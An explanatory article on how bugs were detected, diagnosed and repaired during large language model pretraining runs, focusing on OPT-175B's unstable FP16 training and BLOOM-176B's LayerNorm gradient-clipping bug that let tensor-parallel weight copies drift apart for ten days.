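# Bugs found during large-model training runs: what the public logbooks show

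## Training logbooks and the bugs they record

A training logbook is a dated record, kept by the people running a training job, of what happened and what they changed. A handful of developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have published their logbooks, and a few more have written detailed accounts afterward. Many entries deal with broken machines and restarts. Some describe bugs, which are mistakes in code, settings or data handling, that staff found during training, sometimes long after the damage began. Because the largest runs are private, outsiders learn how such mistakes are found mostly from these documents.

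### How a pretraining run works

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, and usually the longest. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a random number generator fills in from a starting value called the seed. Software then feeds it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that followed, the error at that position is −log p, and the loss is the average of this error over all tokens. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory finished with a loss of 2.03, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13 percent for the correct token.

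The software calculates a gradient from the loss, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer then moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss, by an amount that depends mainly on a setting called the learning rate. Each update uses one batch of data and is called a step. Microsoft AI (2026) reports training its MAI-Base-1 model on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million, which works out to roughly 224,000 steps.

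Most teams add gradient clipping and weight decay to the update. Gradient clipping caps the gradient norm ‖g‖, the overall size of the gradient, at a ceiling c by multiplying the whole gradient by c/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ exceeds c. Weight decay shrinks weights slightly towards zero at each step. Many teams exempt some weights from it, including the gains in LayerNorm layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network.

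The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume. Resuming requires more than the weights. Foreman's list also includes the optimizer's running records of past gradients, which take about twice the space of the model, as well as the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. A crash loses all progress since the last checkpoint, but saving more often slows training. On a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne, each ordinary save held up training for about 24 seconds.

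A single GPU, the type of chip that does this work, is far too small for a large model. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research workshop trained in 2022, had checkpoints of 2.3 terabytes, and each of its GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* puts the whole run at about a million GPU-hours, or 114 years on one GPU. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once:

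- In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different slice of the batch. They average their gradients at the end of the step, so that every copy makes the same update.
- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the weight matrices of a single layer. Each multiplies by its own part, and they combine the results several times per layer, which takes very fast connections. Engineers usually keep this kind of splitting inside one machine.
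- In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers and pass their results along. The software cuts the batch into micro-batches so that later GPUs need not sit idle while earlier ones finish.

BLOOM used all of these. BigScience (2022) spread each copy of the model over 48 GPUs and ran eight copies, using 384 GPUs in all. Some layers, such as LayerNorm, are too small to be worth splitting, so every tensor-parallel rank keeps a full copy of them (a rank is one numbered process in the job, usually one GPU). The copies of these layers should stay identical throughout the run, but ordinary training code doesn't check that they do.

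### What the staff watch

Staff monitor a training run mainly by its loss curve. They usually plot the gradient norm beside it, because a jump in the norm can be an early sign of a jump in the loss. Marin, an open lab that trains its models in public, found that sudden rises in the loss typically followed steps with an unusually large gradient norm.

Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, is useful mainly for monitoring the machines, not the model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. The team expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second on each GPU and treated any lasting deviation as a warning sign. They also logged GPU temperatures and memory use, with automatic alerts for anomalies.

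Staff also score checkpoints at intervals on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions in areas such as reading, arithmetic and programming. These scores arrive less often than the loss and can be hard to interpret. *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI's account of training a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens, reports that the average benchmark score stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens. After a short extra round of training on worked examples, however, the later checkpoints from this period scored higher than the earlier ones on a second set of tests, 66.8 against 65.3. The gain is small and the team did not repeat the measurement with other random seeds, so it is weak evidence that the model was still improving, but it does make the plateau hard to read as a failure.

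Averages can also hide problems. The same model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. In a trial run, the overall measure of how evenly the router spread the tokens looked normal even though routing in layers 15 and 18 had become very uneven.

A falling loss curve shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking training jobs, points out that the curve does not show whether those were the right tokens, whether a checkpoint was saved and reloaded intact, or whether the optimizer applied the update the engineers intended.

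### Hardware failure, instability and bugs

Logbooks record trouble in the order in which it arrived, often before anyone knew what sort of trouble it was. Three kinds need separating.

Hardware failure is the most frequent problem in very large jobs, since one dead machine can stop thousands of others. Foreman counts 419 failures in 54 days for Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The system recovered automatically from 99 percent of them. The failures may come from a few bad machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of Solar Open's training on 504 GPUs, found that three of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine had to be left out.

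Instability means a spike in the loss, or a rise from which the loss does not recover, and it can happen even when the code is correct. Microsoft AI saw several spikes early in the MAI-Base-1 run. The loss recovered quickly each time, and the staff did not change the settings. In their logs, the spikes correlated mostly with programming data and with moments when too many tokens went to a few experts, but this does not establish a cause. The cause of a spike is often uncertain. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a gallery of loss curves in the online handbook ML Engineering, offers educated guesses more often than real explanations.

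A bug is a mistake in code, configuration or data handling. In *No Second Run*, for example, the team sometimes resumed training with a different number of data-parallel copies, and the data loader then failed to keep the previous job's order of examples.

Retrying a failed job is a rough way to tell hardware faults, bugs and instability apart. Foreman distinguishes transient faults, which a retry gets past, from systemic ones, which the retry reproduces. Moving the job to another machine gets rid of a failing GPU, but a bug in the optimizer comes back on any machine because the restarted job runs the same code. Instability is harder to classify this way. The same weights and data may well produce the same spike again, and skipping a batch or lowering the learning rate may avoid the spike without revealing its cause. A bug can also cause a spike, so a curve that looks like plain instability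 does not rule out a bug.

The retry test can be used only after someone notices a symptom. A silent bug is an error in code, configuration or data handling that raises no exception (the error signal that normally halts a program) and lets training continue. In BLOOM, for instance, copies of the LayerNorm weights drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 repaired bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3 percent had produced wrong results without a crash. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the wider term "silent errors" and collects 88 with known causes. About a third were in the users' own code and another third in the training frameworks. The term also covers hardware faults, which made up 12 percent of the cases and which "silent bug" excludes.

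### Detection delay, diagnosis time and repair time

Three intervals describe how long a bug lasted. Detection delay runs from when the bug takes effect until someone notices a problem. Diagnosis time runs from then until someone identifies the cause. Repair time runs from the diagnosis until training resumes with corrected code and with weights that the staff are willing to build on. A bug may take effect long after someone wrote the faulty line. For example, the data-loader fault in *No Second Run* could do no harm until the first restart with a changed number of copies.

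A training job hung on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer in May 2026, and nobody established whether a machine or a program was to blame. According to Foreman's timeline, the job logged its 37th step at 21:06:41 and then produced no more output. A watchdog program that acts after 1,800 seconds without output killed the job at 21:36:41, so detection took half an hour. The recovery script found no error message that pointed to a particular machine, so it replaced one without knowing whether it was faulty. It launched a new attempt four seconds after the kill, and that attempt trained until its time allocation ran out.

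A silent bug does not trigger this kind of watchdog, because the run keeps producing output. Even when a failure is obvious, diagnosis can be slow if people have to find the cause themselves. Wen and colleagues also cite figures from one production platform, where diagnosing a failure serious enough to escalate took 34.7 hours on average.

Each interval can be measured in days, steps, tokens or as a share of the run, and the choice changes how bad a bug looks. Multiplying steps by the batch size gives tokens. A bug that lasted 1,000 steps in Microsoft's run would have affected 134 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the total. The same number of tokens would have been 38 percent of BLOOM's training, which used 350 billion. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after one trillion tokens because of a bug. That is nearly three times BLOOM's total, but only about nine percent of the 11 trillion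 tokens SmolLM3 eventually trained on. Days also depend on the hardware, since a bigger cluster processes more tokens per day.

Fixing a bug may also mean repeating steps that the run had already completed. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), on a 120-billion-parameter model, reports that a saving error spoiled the checkpoint at step 3,009 and that training resumed from the one at step 2,909. The team lost 100 steps, about three percent of those completed so far. When a bug has been corrupting the weights for longer, it is harder to decide how to recover, because the last sound checkpoint may be far back or may not exist.

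### The public record

The daily logbooks are the fullest documents. BigScience published chronicles, training scripts and raw logs for its models of 13, 104 and 176 billion parameters, and it uploaded the raw logs every hour so that anyone could follow along. Meta released a 114-page logbook by the engineers on call during the training of OPT-175B. Entries written at the time preserve dates and wrong guesses, which makes them the best source for measuring intervals. They are weaker on explanation and have gaps. The online reference page *OPT-175B* counts 63 calendar days between the start and end of that run, while Susan Zhang, one of its engineers, has given 56. The page does not explain the difference.

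A retrospective organizes the events of a run once the outcome is known, and it usually explains more than a logbook but includes less detail. Marin says the account of its 8-billion-parameter model covers the mistakes made, and warns that a text written after the run may contain minor inaccuracies. Totals also tend to omit abandoned work. The official count of 6.4 trillion tokens for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model excludes short diagnostic restarts and a discarded final phase of more than a trillion tokens, so a reader who wants to measure the training lost to errors has to add these back. Summaries omit even more. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) gives what it calls the short version and refers readers to the retrospective for every spike and switch.

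Some developers describe the training run in an appendix to a scientific paper, as Bloomberg did for BloombergGPT. An appendix has room for the events that shaped the final model, but little for the days before and after them.

Technical reports, now the usual format for large models, vary most in how much they record. Microsoft AI covers the course of the loss in a few sentences and one unsmoothed graph. It states that the staff skipped no batches and changed no settings by hand, but it gives no step numbers for the spikes. *No Second Run* lists five faults with their fixes and says that diagnosing all five took roughly a month, but it doesn't date them separately. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the reports on OLMo, the open models of the Allen Institute for AI, with considerable detail on data, filtering and configuration. A full configuration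 lets others see what the team ran, but not what went wrong or when. Hugging Face complains that published reports in general "only show what worked".

The public records begin in 2021 with BigScience's attempts to train a 104-billion-parameter model. The uploads in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) run from 24 September to 30 November. Hugging Face later called those months of training a complete failure and blamed the 16-bit number format FP16, which cannot hold values above roughly 65,000. The logbook still proved useful, since BLOOM switched to a format with a much wider range. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from six runs, the latest from 2023. The table adds the main accounts since then.

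| Model | Developer | Date | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104B experiments | BigScience | run in 2021 | chronicle and raw logs |
| OPT-175B | Meta | run November 2021 to January 2022 | on-call logbook |
| BLOOM-176B | BigScience | run March to July 2022 | chronicle and raw logs |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 2022 | logbook |
| IDEFICS-80B | Hugging Face | 2023 | chronicle and list of lessons |
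| BloombergGPT (50B) | Bloomberg | 2023 | appendix to a paper |
| OLMo series | Allen Institute for AI | from 2024 | technical reports |
| Marin 8B and 32B | Marin | 2025 | retrospectives |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | Hugging Face | October 2025 | retrospective within a training guide |
| MAI-Base-1 (1T) | Microsoft AI | June 2026 | technical report |
| AuroraGPT (2B to 80B) | Argonne National Laboratory | August 2026 | lecture |
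| 801-30B | SII and Xinxu AI | November 2026 | technical report |

Most daily logbooks come from the early years and from runs on hardware that is modest by present standards. BLOOM used 384 GPUs, GLM-130B used 768 and OPT-175B used about a thousand, while Microsoft used 8,192 for MAI-Base-1. Few bugs are known even from the documented runs, because developers choose what to publish and cannot report bugs they never found. Of the 88 silent errors Jiang and colleagues collected, 86 came from software issue trackers and discussion forums, and only two from industrial reports.

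## OPT-175B: telling bugs from hardware failures and unstable training

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022 and released it in May 2022. It wanted to match OpenAI's GPT-3 with a model that outside researchers could study. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI said it was also releasing all its development notes, including the logbook, so that others could build on the work. The engineers kept a companion logbook for the smaller models in the series.

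*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the models, covers the course of the run in less than a page. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote the logbook and draw lessons from it. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial notes on a talk that Susan Zhang gave at a workshop in December 2022. Together, these sources identify one error in the training code. They also describe a long series of crashes and divergences, and the causes of the divergences are much less certain.

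### A month of false starts

According to Teague, the project had five engineers, about 1,000 GPUs and three months. The team estimated that training needed about 33 days of uninterrupted running, which left roughly two months for design and tuning. The reference page *OPT-175B* gives the total computation as 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. At the best rate in the paper, 147 trillion operations per second per GPU, 992 GPUs would finish in 34 days, so the team's estimate was sound.

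The engineers began with "kitchen-sink" runs on a smaller model to test the code, details of the architecture and different mixtures of data. These runs exposed serious problems with the dataset before the full-scale run. The course notes don't identify the problems, but Zhang and colleagues describe two changes to the data that may be related. They found that the Pile, a large public collection of text, had especially many duplicate documents, and they removed duplicates across all their sources. They also left out parts of the Pile, some of them because they tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. This was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves unclear whether the text was merely unusual or someone had made a mistake in preparing it.

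The team made about ten false starts in its first month on the large model. It took its initial settings from other work in the same laboratory, then reduced the weight decay, moved towards the settings published for GPT-3 and adjusted the gradient clipping. It often tried a change and then reversed it. During this period, the engineers found a bug in the tensor parallelism code. According to the course notes, the bug had already wasted some of the early tuning runs.

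Neither account gives the date of the discovery, the symptom that led to it or the faulty operation. Teague's order of events places the discovery within the first month, so the bug probably affected the project for a few weeks at most. The accounts don't allow a more precise estimate of the detection delay.

Engineers tune a model by changing a setting and watching the loss. If the code splits a matrix wrongly, or combines the partial results wrongly, the GPUs compute a different model from the intended one, and a lower weight decay may look better or worse only because of the mistake. The loss can still fall, because the optimizer reduces the error of whatever model the code computes. So for part of that month the team was choosing settings based on results that a bug had distorted, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed the problem.

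A small test can catch this kind of error. The course notes recommend fixing the random seed, passing a fixed input through the model and comparing the outputs and gradients with those from a second method that should give the same answer. For tensor parallelism, the obvious second method is to run the same small model on a single GPU, where nothing is split. The results should match except for rounding. The notes point to similar tests in the code base behind OPT-175B, but don't specify whether the engineers wrote them before or after finding the bug.

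### Run 11, run 12 and the failing machines

After about a month, the team settled on its best guesses and launched run 11, the first attempt at a full training run. The engineers soon had to stop and restart it. They lowered the clipping threshold, replaced the GeLU activation function with the simpler ReLU, changed how the model represents each word's position, and tried a published formula that they expected to improve stability. They concluded from the live curves that the run had major problems and abandoned it for run 12, which became the released model. The two figures for the length of training may differ because the 63 days include run 11 and Zhang's 56 days do not, but this is only a guess.

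The team restarted run 12 many times. According to a logbook entry in the course notes, they requeued the job as "12.52a" after a machine went down, which suggests that they had started more than fifty segments by then. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failure and more than 100 hosts (the machines that hold the GPUs) cycled out over two months. They estimate 70 or more automatic restarts from the difference between the hosts removed and the manual restarts, which assumes roughly one host per restart. Together, these figures imply a hardware interruption every 13 or 14 hours. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per host, the job used 124 hosts at a time, so the number removed was close to the size of the whole cluster.

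The engineers had a settled procedure for hardware faults, the manual restart. They paused the run, used diagnostic tests to find suspect machines, took those out of service and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. During run 11 they had learned to keep a few GPUs in reserve. Meta had given them 1,024 GPUs, and the 32 that the job did not use would make four spare hosts.

Some interruptions fit none of the usual categories. A commenter in a forum thread started by nharada quotes a logbook entry in which the cloud provider accidentally deleted the entire cluster while trying to top up the spare machines. This human error had an immediate and obvious effect, and it did not affect the model's weights.

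The *OPT-175B* page estimates that the job made useful progress for between 52 and 59 percent of the calendar time. The calculation uses the highest speed Meta reported, so the true share was probably somewhat larger. The estimate also doesn't separate time lost to failed machines from time lost when the team discarded steps and went back to an earlier checkpoint, which is the kind of loss that might involve a bug.

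### How FP16 loss scaling works

During the divergences, the engineers relied most on a signal that came from the number format. They stored the model's weights in FP16, which uses 16 bits per number instead of the usual 32, and kept the optimizer's records in 32 bits. This arrangement is called mixed precision. Georgia Tech's *L15 NLP* describes the common version, in which weights and gradients take 16 bits each and the optimizer holds a 32-bit copy of the weights and its two running averages. Using 16-bit numbers saves memory and speeds up computation on the GPUs.

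The drawback is a narrow range. Besides its ceiling, which is exactly 65,504, FP16 has a floor: the smallest positive number it can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Many gradients in a large model are smaller than that. The hardware rounds them to zero, an error called underflow, and the weights concerned learn nothing from that step. Zhang and colleagues used a remedy that Micikevicius and colleagues had described in 2017, dynamic loss scaling. In its usual form it works as follows:

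1. The software multiplies the loss by a scale factor S, for example 32,768, before it calculates any gradients.
2. By the chain rule of calculus, every gradient then comes out S times larger. A gradient of 10⁻⁸, which would have become zero, is now about 0.0003, and FP16 can hold it.
3. The software checks the gradients for infinities and for "not a number" values, which result from undefined operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity.
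4. If it finds none, it converts the gradients to 32 bits, divides them by S to restore their true size and passes them on for clipping and the weight update.
5. If it finds any, it throws the gradients away, skips the update and reduces S, usually by half. A gradient of 3 overflows when S is 32,768, because the product is about 98,000. At 16,384 the product is about 49,000, which fits.
6. After a set number of steps without an overflow, it doubles S again.

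In a healthy run, S therefore stays a little below the level at which the largest gradients overflow, and the software occasionally skips a step. If the gradients grow, S falls. After fifteen halvings it drops from 32,768 to 1, and scaling no longer enlarges the gradients. Below 1, the software shrinks the gradients to keep them from overflowing, and the small ones that scaling was supposed to protect round to zero. This is why the OPT team regarded a scale of at least 1 as healthy.

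Sometimes S kept falling towards zero. Lowering S fixes an overflow in the gradients, but activations, the values that layers pass to one another, can also exceed 65,504 and become infinite. The model calculates them in the forward pass, while making its predictions and before the loss is multiplied by S. Lowering S therefore can't prevent the overflow, and the software keeps skipping updates and halving S.

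That is a good reason to watch the activations as well, and the team tracked their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) in the final layer. Zhang and colleagues report that loss divergences correlated with spikes in this norm and with the loss scale crashing to zero. According to Teague, trouble with the loss scale often came before the instabilities in run 12, so it was useful as an early warning.

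The loss scale was much less useful for identifying the cause. It falls when numbers grow too large, which can result from a learning rate that is too high, a strange batch of text, a GPU that returns wrong results, or an error in the code that adds up partial results from several GPUs.

### Remedies for divergence

When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activation norm drifted downward instead of growing without limit. The learning rate changes clearly affected the validation curve, which shows the model's error on text held back from training.

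The paper's list of settings gives some reason to think the learning rate was too high from the start. The peak rate mostly falls as the models get larger, from 0.0006 at 125 million parameters to 0.00008 at 66 billion, but then rises to 0.00012 for the 175-billion-parameter model.

Early in training, the team also lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping now shrank a gradient with a norm of 2 by 85 percent instead of 50 percent. The change matters most for isolated large gradients, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor has little effect with the team's optimizer, AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. Zhang and colleagues say only that the lower threshold helped with stability.

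In another experiment, the team replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Progress soon stalled, and they switched back. The paper calls this vanilla SGD, but Teague's notes describe an attempt to approximate it, and the difference could matter.

SGD and AdamW also need very different learning rates. At a rate of 0.0001, with the gradient norm capped at 1, one SGD step can change the weights by no more than 0.0001 in total. AdamW can change each weight by nearly the learning rate, which over 175 billion weights can add up to a total change of about 40, some 400,000 times as large. Unless the engineers raised the rate enormously, SGD would have barely changed the model. The paper doesn't give the rate they used, so the plateau may have been due to a badly chosen learning rate and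 is poor evidence about whether AdamW was causing the instability.

Resetting the loss scale by hand let the run recover from some divergences but not others. The successes are consistent with a brief burst of large values that lowered the scale and then ended. In the failures, the cause of the large values was presumably still present.

The team also moved to a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's library for training large models. Zhang and colleagues say that this "reduced pressure on activation norms and improved throughput", but don't explain why.

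### Could the remedies have hidden a bug?

Lowering the learning rate shrinks every update, including incorrect ones. If a bug moves some weights in the wrong direction at each step, halving the rate roughly halves that movement. The loss may then recover and the activation norm may settle, and the staff will reasonably conclude that they have dealt with an instability, even though the bug is still there. Tighter gradient clipping can similarly hide a bug that occasionally produces huge gradients.

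Restarting from an earlier checkpoint also doesn't show whether a bug, a hardware failure or unstable training caused the problem. If a bug was already active when that checkpoint was saved, its weights are damaged too, and a loss scale above 1 would not reveal this. The team also changed the checkpoint and the learning rate together, so a successful restart could not show which change had helped.

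Of these remedies, the Megatron upgrade is the most likely to have fixed a bug, because it changed the code. OPT-175B used Megatron's form of tensor parallelism, and the team had already found one bug in tensor parallelism. The new version may have corrected another. It may instead have done the same calculation in a different order or with higher precision in a few places, which can keep FP16 values within range even if the old code had no bug. Or the improvement may have come from something else that changed at the same restart.

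Engineers can usually tell these possibilities apart by loading the same checkpoint into both versions, feeding each the same batches and comparing the activations layer by layer. If the activations match exactly, the upgrade was not responsible. Small differences across many layers would suggest rounding, and a large difference starting in one layer would suggest an error there. The paper reports no such comparison. The new version was also faster, so the team had a good reason to keep it whatever the explanation.

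The evidence still favors ordinary instability for most of the trouble. FP16, the format that BigScience blamed for its failed 104-billion-parameter runs, is enough to explain a falling loss scale and overflowing activations. BLOOM instead used bfloat16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers. In the discussion after Zhang's talk, Teague recorded the failure to use bfloat16 for OPT-175B as an oversight. FP16 was a poor choice, but the software implemented it correctly, so the choice doesn't count as a bug in the sense used here.

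The finished model's results also make a severe undetected error unlikely, since it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of the tasks on which Meta compared them. A milder error could have reduced the model's accuracy somewhat without being noticed, particularly because the two models trained on different text and Meta could not always reproduce GPT-3's published scores.

The team also trained the 66-billion-parameter model, with the same batch size and a peak learning rate a third lower, and found it even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter model. This is hard to square with the simplest explanation of the instability, that the model was too large and the learning rate too high for FP16. The difference might be due to chance, some detail of the smaller model's architecture, or a fault in code that the two models shared, though nothing in the published accounts points to a particular fault.

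The team had little opportunity to pursue such questions. In the abstract for a later talk, Zhang concedes that experiments at this scale look "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to test every choice (posted by Fu, 2023, in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). According to Teague's notes, the team made decisions mostly by debate, without a formal process for experiments, and many of the problems were hard to reproduce in smaller models.

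The logbook also contains a warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, a twelve-hour comparison of the two Megatron versions on the whole cluster would have cost $30,000, a little under one percent of the cost of running the cluster for 56 days.

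## BLOOM-176B: weights that drifted apart for ten days

BLOOM's training was much calmer than OPT-175B's. BigScience launched the job on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, on 11 March 2022 and ran it for about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs. The loss spiked once and soon recovered. But during the first ten days, a bug in the optimizer made copies of weights that should have stayed identical drift apart, while the curves the staff monitored looked normal.

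The run used a new optimizer, which Olatunji Ruwase wrote in January 2022 for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for large training jobs. After the failures with FP16, the project needed an optimizer that worked with bfloat16. Hugging Face recalls the two months before the launch as the hardest part of the project, because the team got its A100s only at the end and still had to debug the optimizer. According to BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the specification and operating notes for the run, the job used a DeepSpeed development branch that had not yet been merged into the main code.

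### How the clipping went wrong

BigScience clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1. To compute the norm, each of the four tensor-parallel ranks that share BLOOM's large matrices sums the squares of its own gradients, and the ranks then add their totals together. This works for a split matrix because each rank holds a different piece. But LayerNorm isn't split, so all four ranks hold the same gradients for it, and adding the totals would count them four times. The code therefore has to leave unsplit layers out of the norm calculation on every rank except the first.

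The code must then shrink every gradient. In the slides for a conference talk, Jiang and colleagues trace the bug to this step. One function gathered gradients for both purposes, and it applied the skip even when gathering those to be clipped. As a result, the first rank clipped its LayerNorm gradients, while the other three used theirs at full size. All four clipped the split matrices correctly. Judging by BLOOM's dimensions, its LayerNorm layers contain only about four million of its 176 billion weights.

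Suppose two ranks each hold a copy of the same LayerNorm gain, with a value of 1, and a step produces a gradient norm of 4. Clipping should multiply every gradient by 1/4. Both ranks calculate a gradient of 0.8 for the gain, but only the first reduces it, to 0.2. With plain SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, the first copy moves to 0.98 and the second to 0.92. The training code doesn't resynchronize the copies, and each later clipped step can widen the gap.

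### Why the loss curve stayed quiet

BLOOM used AdamW, and with this optimizer the effect is much weaker. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradient g, and v, of the square of its gradient. With BLOOM's settings, and leaving out weight decay and a correction that matters only at the start, each step does the following:

- m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
- v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

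Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate and ε is 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. If one rank multiplies every gradient by a constant c and another rank doesn't, then on the first rank m is c times as large and v is c² times as large, so √v is also c times as large. The c cancels in the division, and both copies move by the same amount. ε makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but at a gradient norm of 1 the typical gradient of a single BLOOM weight is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, more than two hundred times ε. If every step had a norm of 4, the two copies in the example would hardly separate.

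The two copies separate when the clipping factor varies. Suppose the norm has been steady at 1, so that neither rank clips anything, and the gradient of some gain has been steady at 0.1. Both copies then move by η at each step. Then, for a single step, every gradient is four times as large. The first rank clips 0.4 back to 0.1, so its copy still moves by η. On the second rank, m rises to 0.13 and √v to about 0.132, so its copy moves by 0.98η. The gap keeps growing because the large gradient affects v for longer than it affects m. About 14 steps later, the second copy is moving about 9 percent less per step than the first, and by the time the effect has died out, the two are about 3.5η apart. At BLOOM's highest learning rate, 0.00006, this is roughly 0.0002.

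The run's notes include two log lines showing the gradient norm. It was 0.765 at step 3,707 of an early attempt with very small batches, and 0.132 at step 85,376, late in the real run. Both are below the ceiling, so the software did not clip the gradients on those steps. Two steps are a very small sample, but together with the single loss spike they suggest clipping was occasional for much of the run. It was probably more frequent in the first days, when the bug was active, because gradients tend to be larger and noisier early in training.

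The number format would also have hidden some of the drift, because the model calculates with the optimizer's 32-bit weights rounded to bfloat16. Near 1, where LayerNorm gains normally start, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are at least 0.0039 apart. Two copies that differ by 0.0002 will usually round to the same value, and when they do, the ranks still make identical calculations.

Even a larger gap might not have raised the loss. In most of the model, a LayerNorm's output goes to a matrix split across ranks, and each rank uses its own copy of the gains with its own slice. If a gain is 2 percent too high on one rank, the corresponding weights in that rank's slice can be 2 percent lower to compensate. The optimizer tends to find such corrections because it adjusts each slice using the signals that rank produced. The extra LayerNorm directly after BLOOM's word embeddings is an exception, since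 part of its output bypasses the matrices. In effect, BigScience was training a slightly different model than it had designed, with four sets of gains instead of one, and the loss measured how well that model predicted text. The smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the copies stayed close.

### The cost of merging the copies

The four sets of gains become a problem when someone needs a single set. According to Jiang and colleagues, this happens when developers merge the pieces into one file to release the model or train it further, and when they rearrange the pieces to change how many GPUs share the model. BigScience's conversion tool joins the slices of split weights end to end and averages some of the other weights. With averaged gains, every slice receives signals on a slightly different scale from the one it was trained on, and the compensations described above become errors.

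Jiang and colleagues measured this by training a small language model with the same bug. They trained it on program code, using four tensor-parallel ranks and two data-parallel copies, and compared its loss before and after merging. At 2,000 steps, merging raised the loss by 1.14 percent on the validation set and 2.74 percent on the test set. At 4,000 steps, the increases were 3.05 and 4.67 percent. The 4.67 percent increase took the test loss from about 1.01 to 1.05, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from roughly 37 to 35 percent.

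The experiment confirms that the bug does damage and that the damage can grow as training continues. It is less useful for estimating what would have happened to BLOOM. The individual percentages are rough, since at 2,000 steps the result on one set of text was more than twice the result on the other. The outcome must also depend on the learning rate and on how often the software clips.

It also shows that eight processes were enough to reproduce the fault. Before the launch, BigScience had found several problems that appeared only when it used all 48 machines, such as a hang that went away when the engineers changed how the GPUs launch their calculations. But running one clipped step on two GPUs and comparing the LayerNorm copies would have revealed the clipping bug.

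### Discovery and dates

The developers found the divergence by luck while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues, who use the case to argue for their automatic checker TrainCheck, don't say what that error was.

Without that accident, the bug might have lasted until 4 July, day 115, when BigScience moved the run from 48 machines to 24 and had to convert the checkpoint. By then the model had completed its first pass through the data. Averaging mismatched copies produces no error message, so the first symptom would probably have been a jump in the loss after the restart.

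According to the slides, the team took ten days from the launch to notice the bug, which would be 21 March, and four more to diagnose and fix it. An engineer's work over the next few days fits this timeline. By late on 24 March, the engineer had drafted a workaround specifically for the LayerNorm weights, so the team must have known by then which weights were wrong. On 25 March, the same engineer wrote about updating the main job's branch and restarting the training.

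Other figures in the same researchers' paper are harder to reconcile. One passage gives 12 days for diagnosing and resolving the problem. Another gives nine days, on top of the ten before detection, for merging the weights and limiting the harm. The figures nearly agree if training resumed with the workaround on 25 March and nine days of work on the weights followed. That work would have ended on 3 April, 13 days after the discovery rather than 12. This is a guess, but it would mean that detection took ten days, diagnosis took at most four, and the repair allowed training to resume almost at once but took over a week to finish.

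Ten days is about a tenth of the run's duration, but probably a smaller share of its tokens, because BigScience began with batches of 192 sequences and gradually raised them to 2,048, and the GPUs ran at about half speed on the small batches. The job would have processed 17 billion tokens in ten days at half speed, or 35 billion at full speed. The bug therefore affected between 5 and 10 percent of the training before anyone noticed it, less any time when the job was down.

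### Repairing the code and the weights

The clipping fix was small. It appears as "Also clip all tp rank parameters" among the revisions listed in DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, the update that added the new optimizer to the main library. Seven other entries on the list also concern clipping or the gradient norm, so clipping had evidently been a weak spot. Another entry, "Matching loss with fp16", suggests that the developers tested the optimizer by comparing its loss with that of the older FP16 version. Such a comparison catches many mistakes, but it could easily miss one that barely changes the loss.

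Correcting the code could not undo the drift that had already happened. BigScience kept its last 15 to 20 intermediate checkpoints so that it could go back to an earlier one, the usual remedy. But the bug had been present since the launch, so every checkpoint late enough to be worth keeping was suspect. Restarting from scratch on 25 March would have discarded up to 129,000 GPU-hours of training, about an eighth of the run's eventual total.

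The team decided to keep the weights and repair them. In *Sync layer norm*, thomasw21 (2022) proposed a temporary measure in which the ranks would average their copies of each LayerNorm weight at every forward pass and compute with the average. A colleague who posts as stas00 told Ruwase that this would do until they could fix the 32-bit weights.

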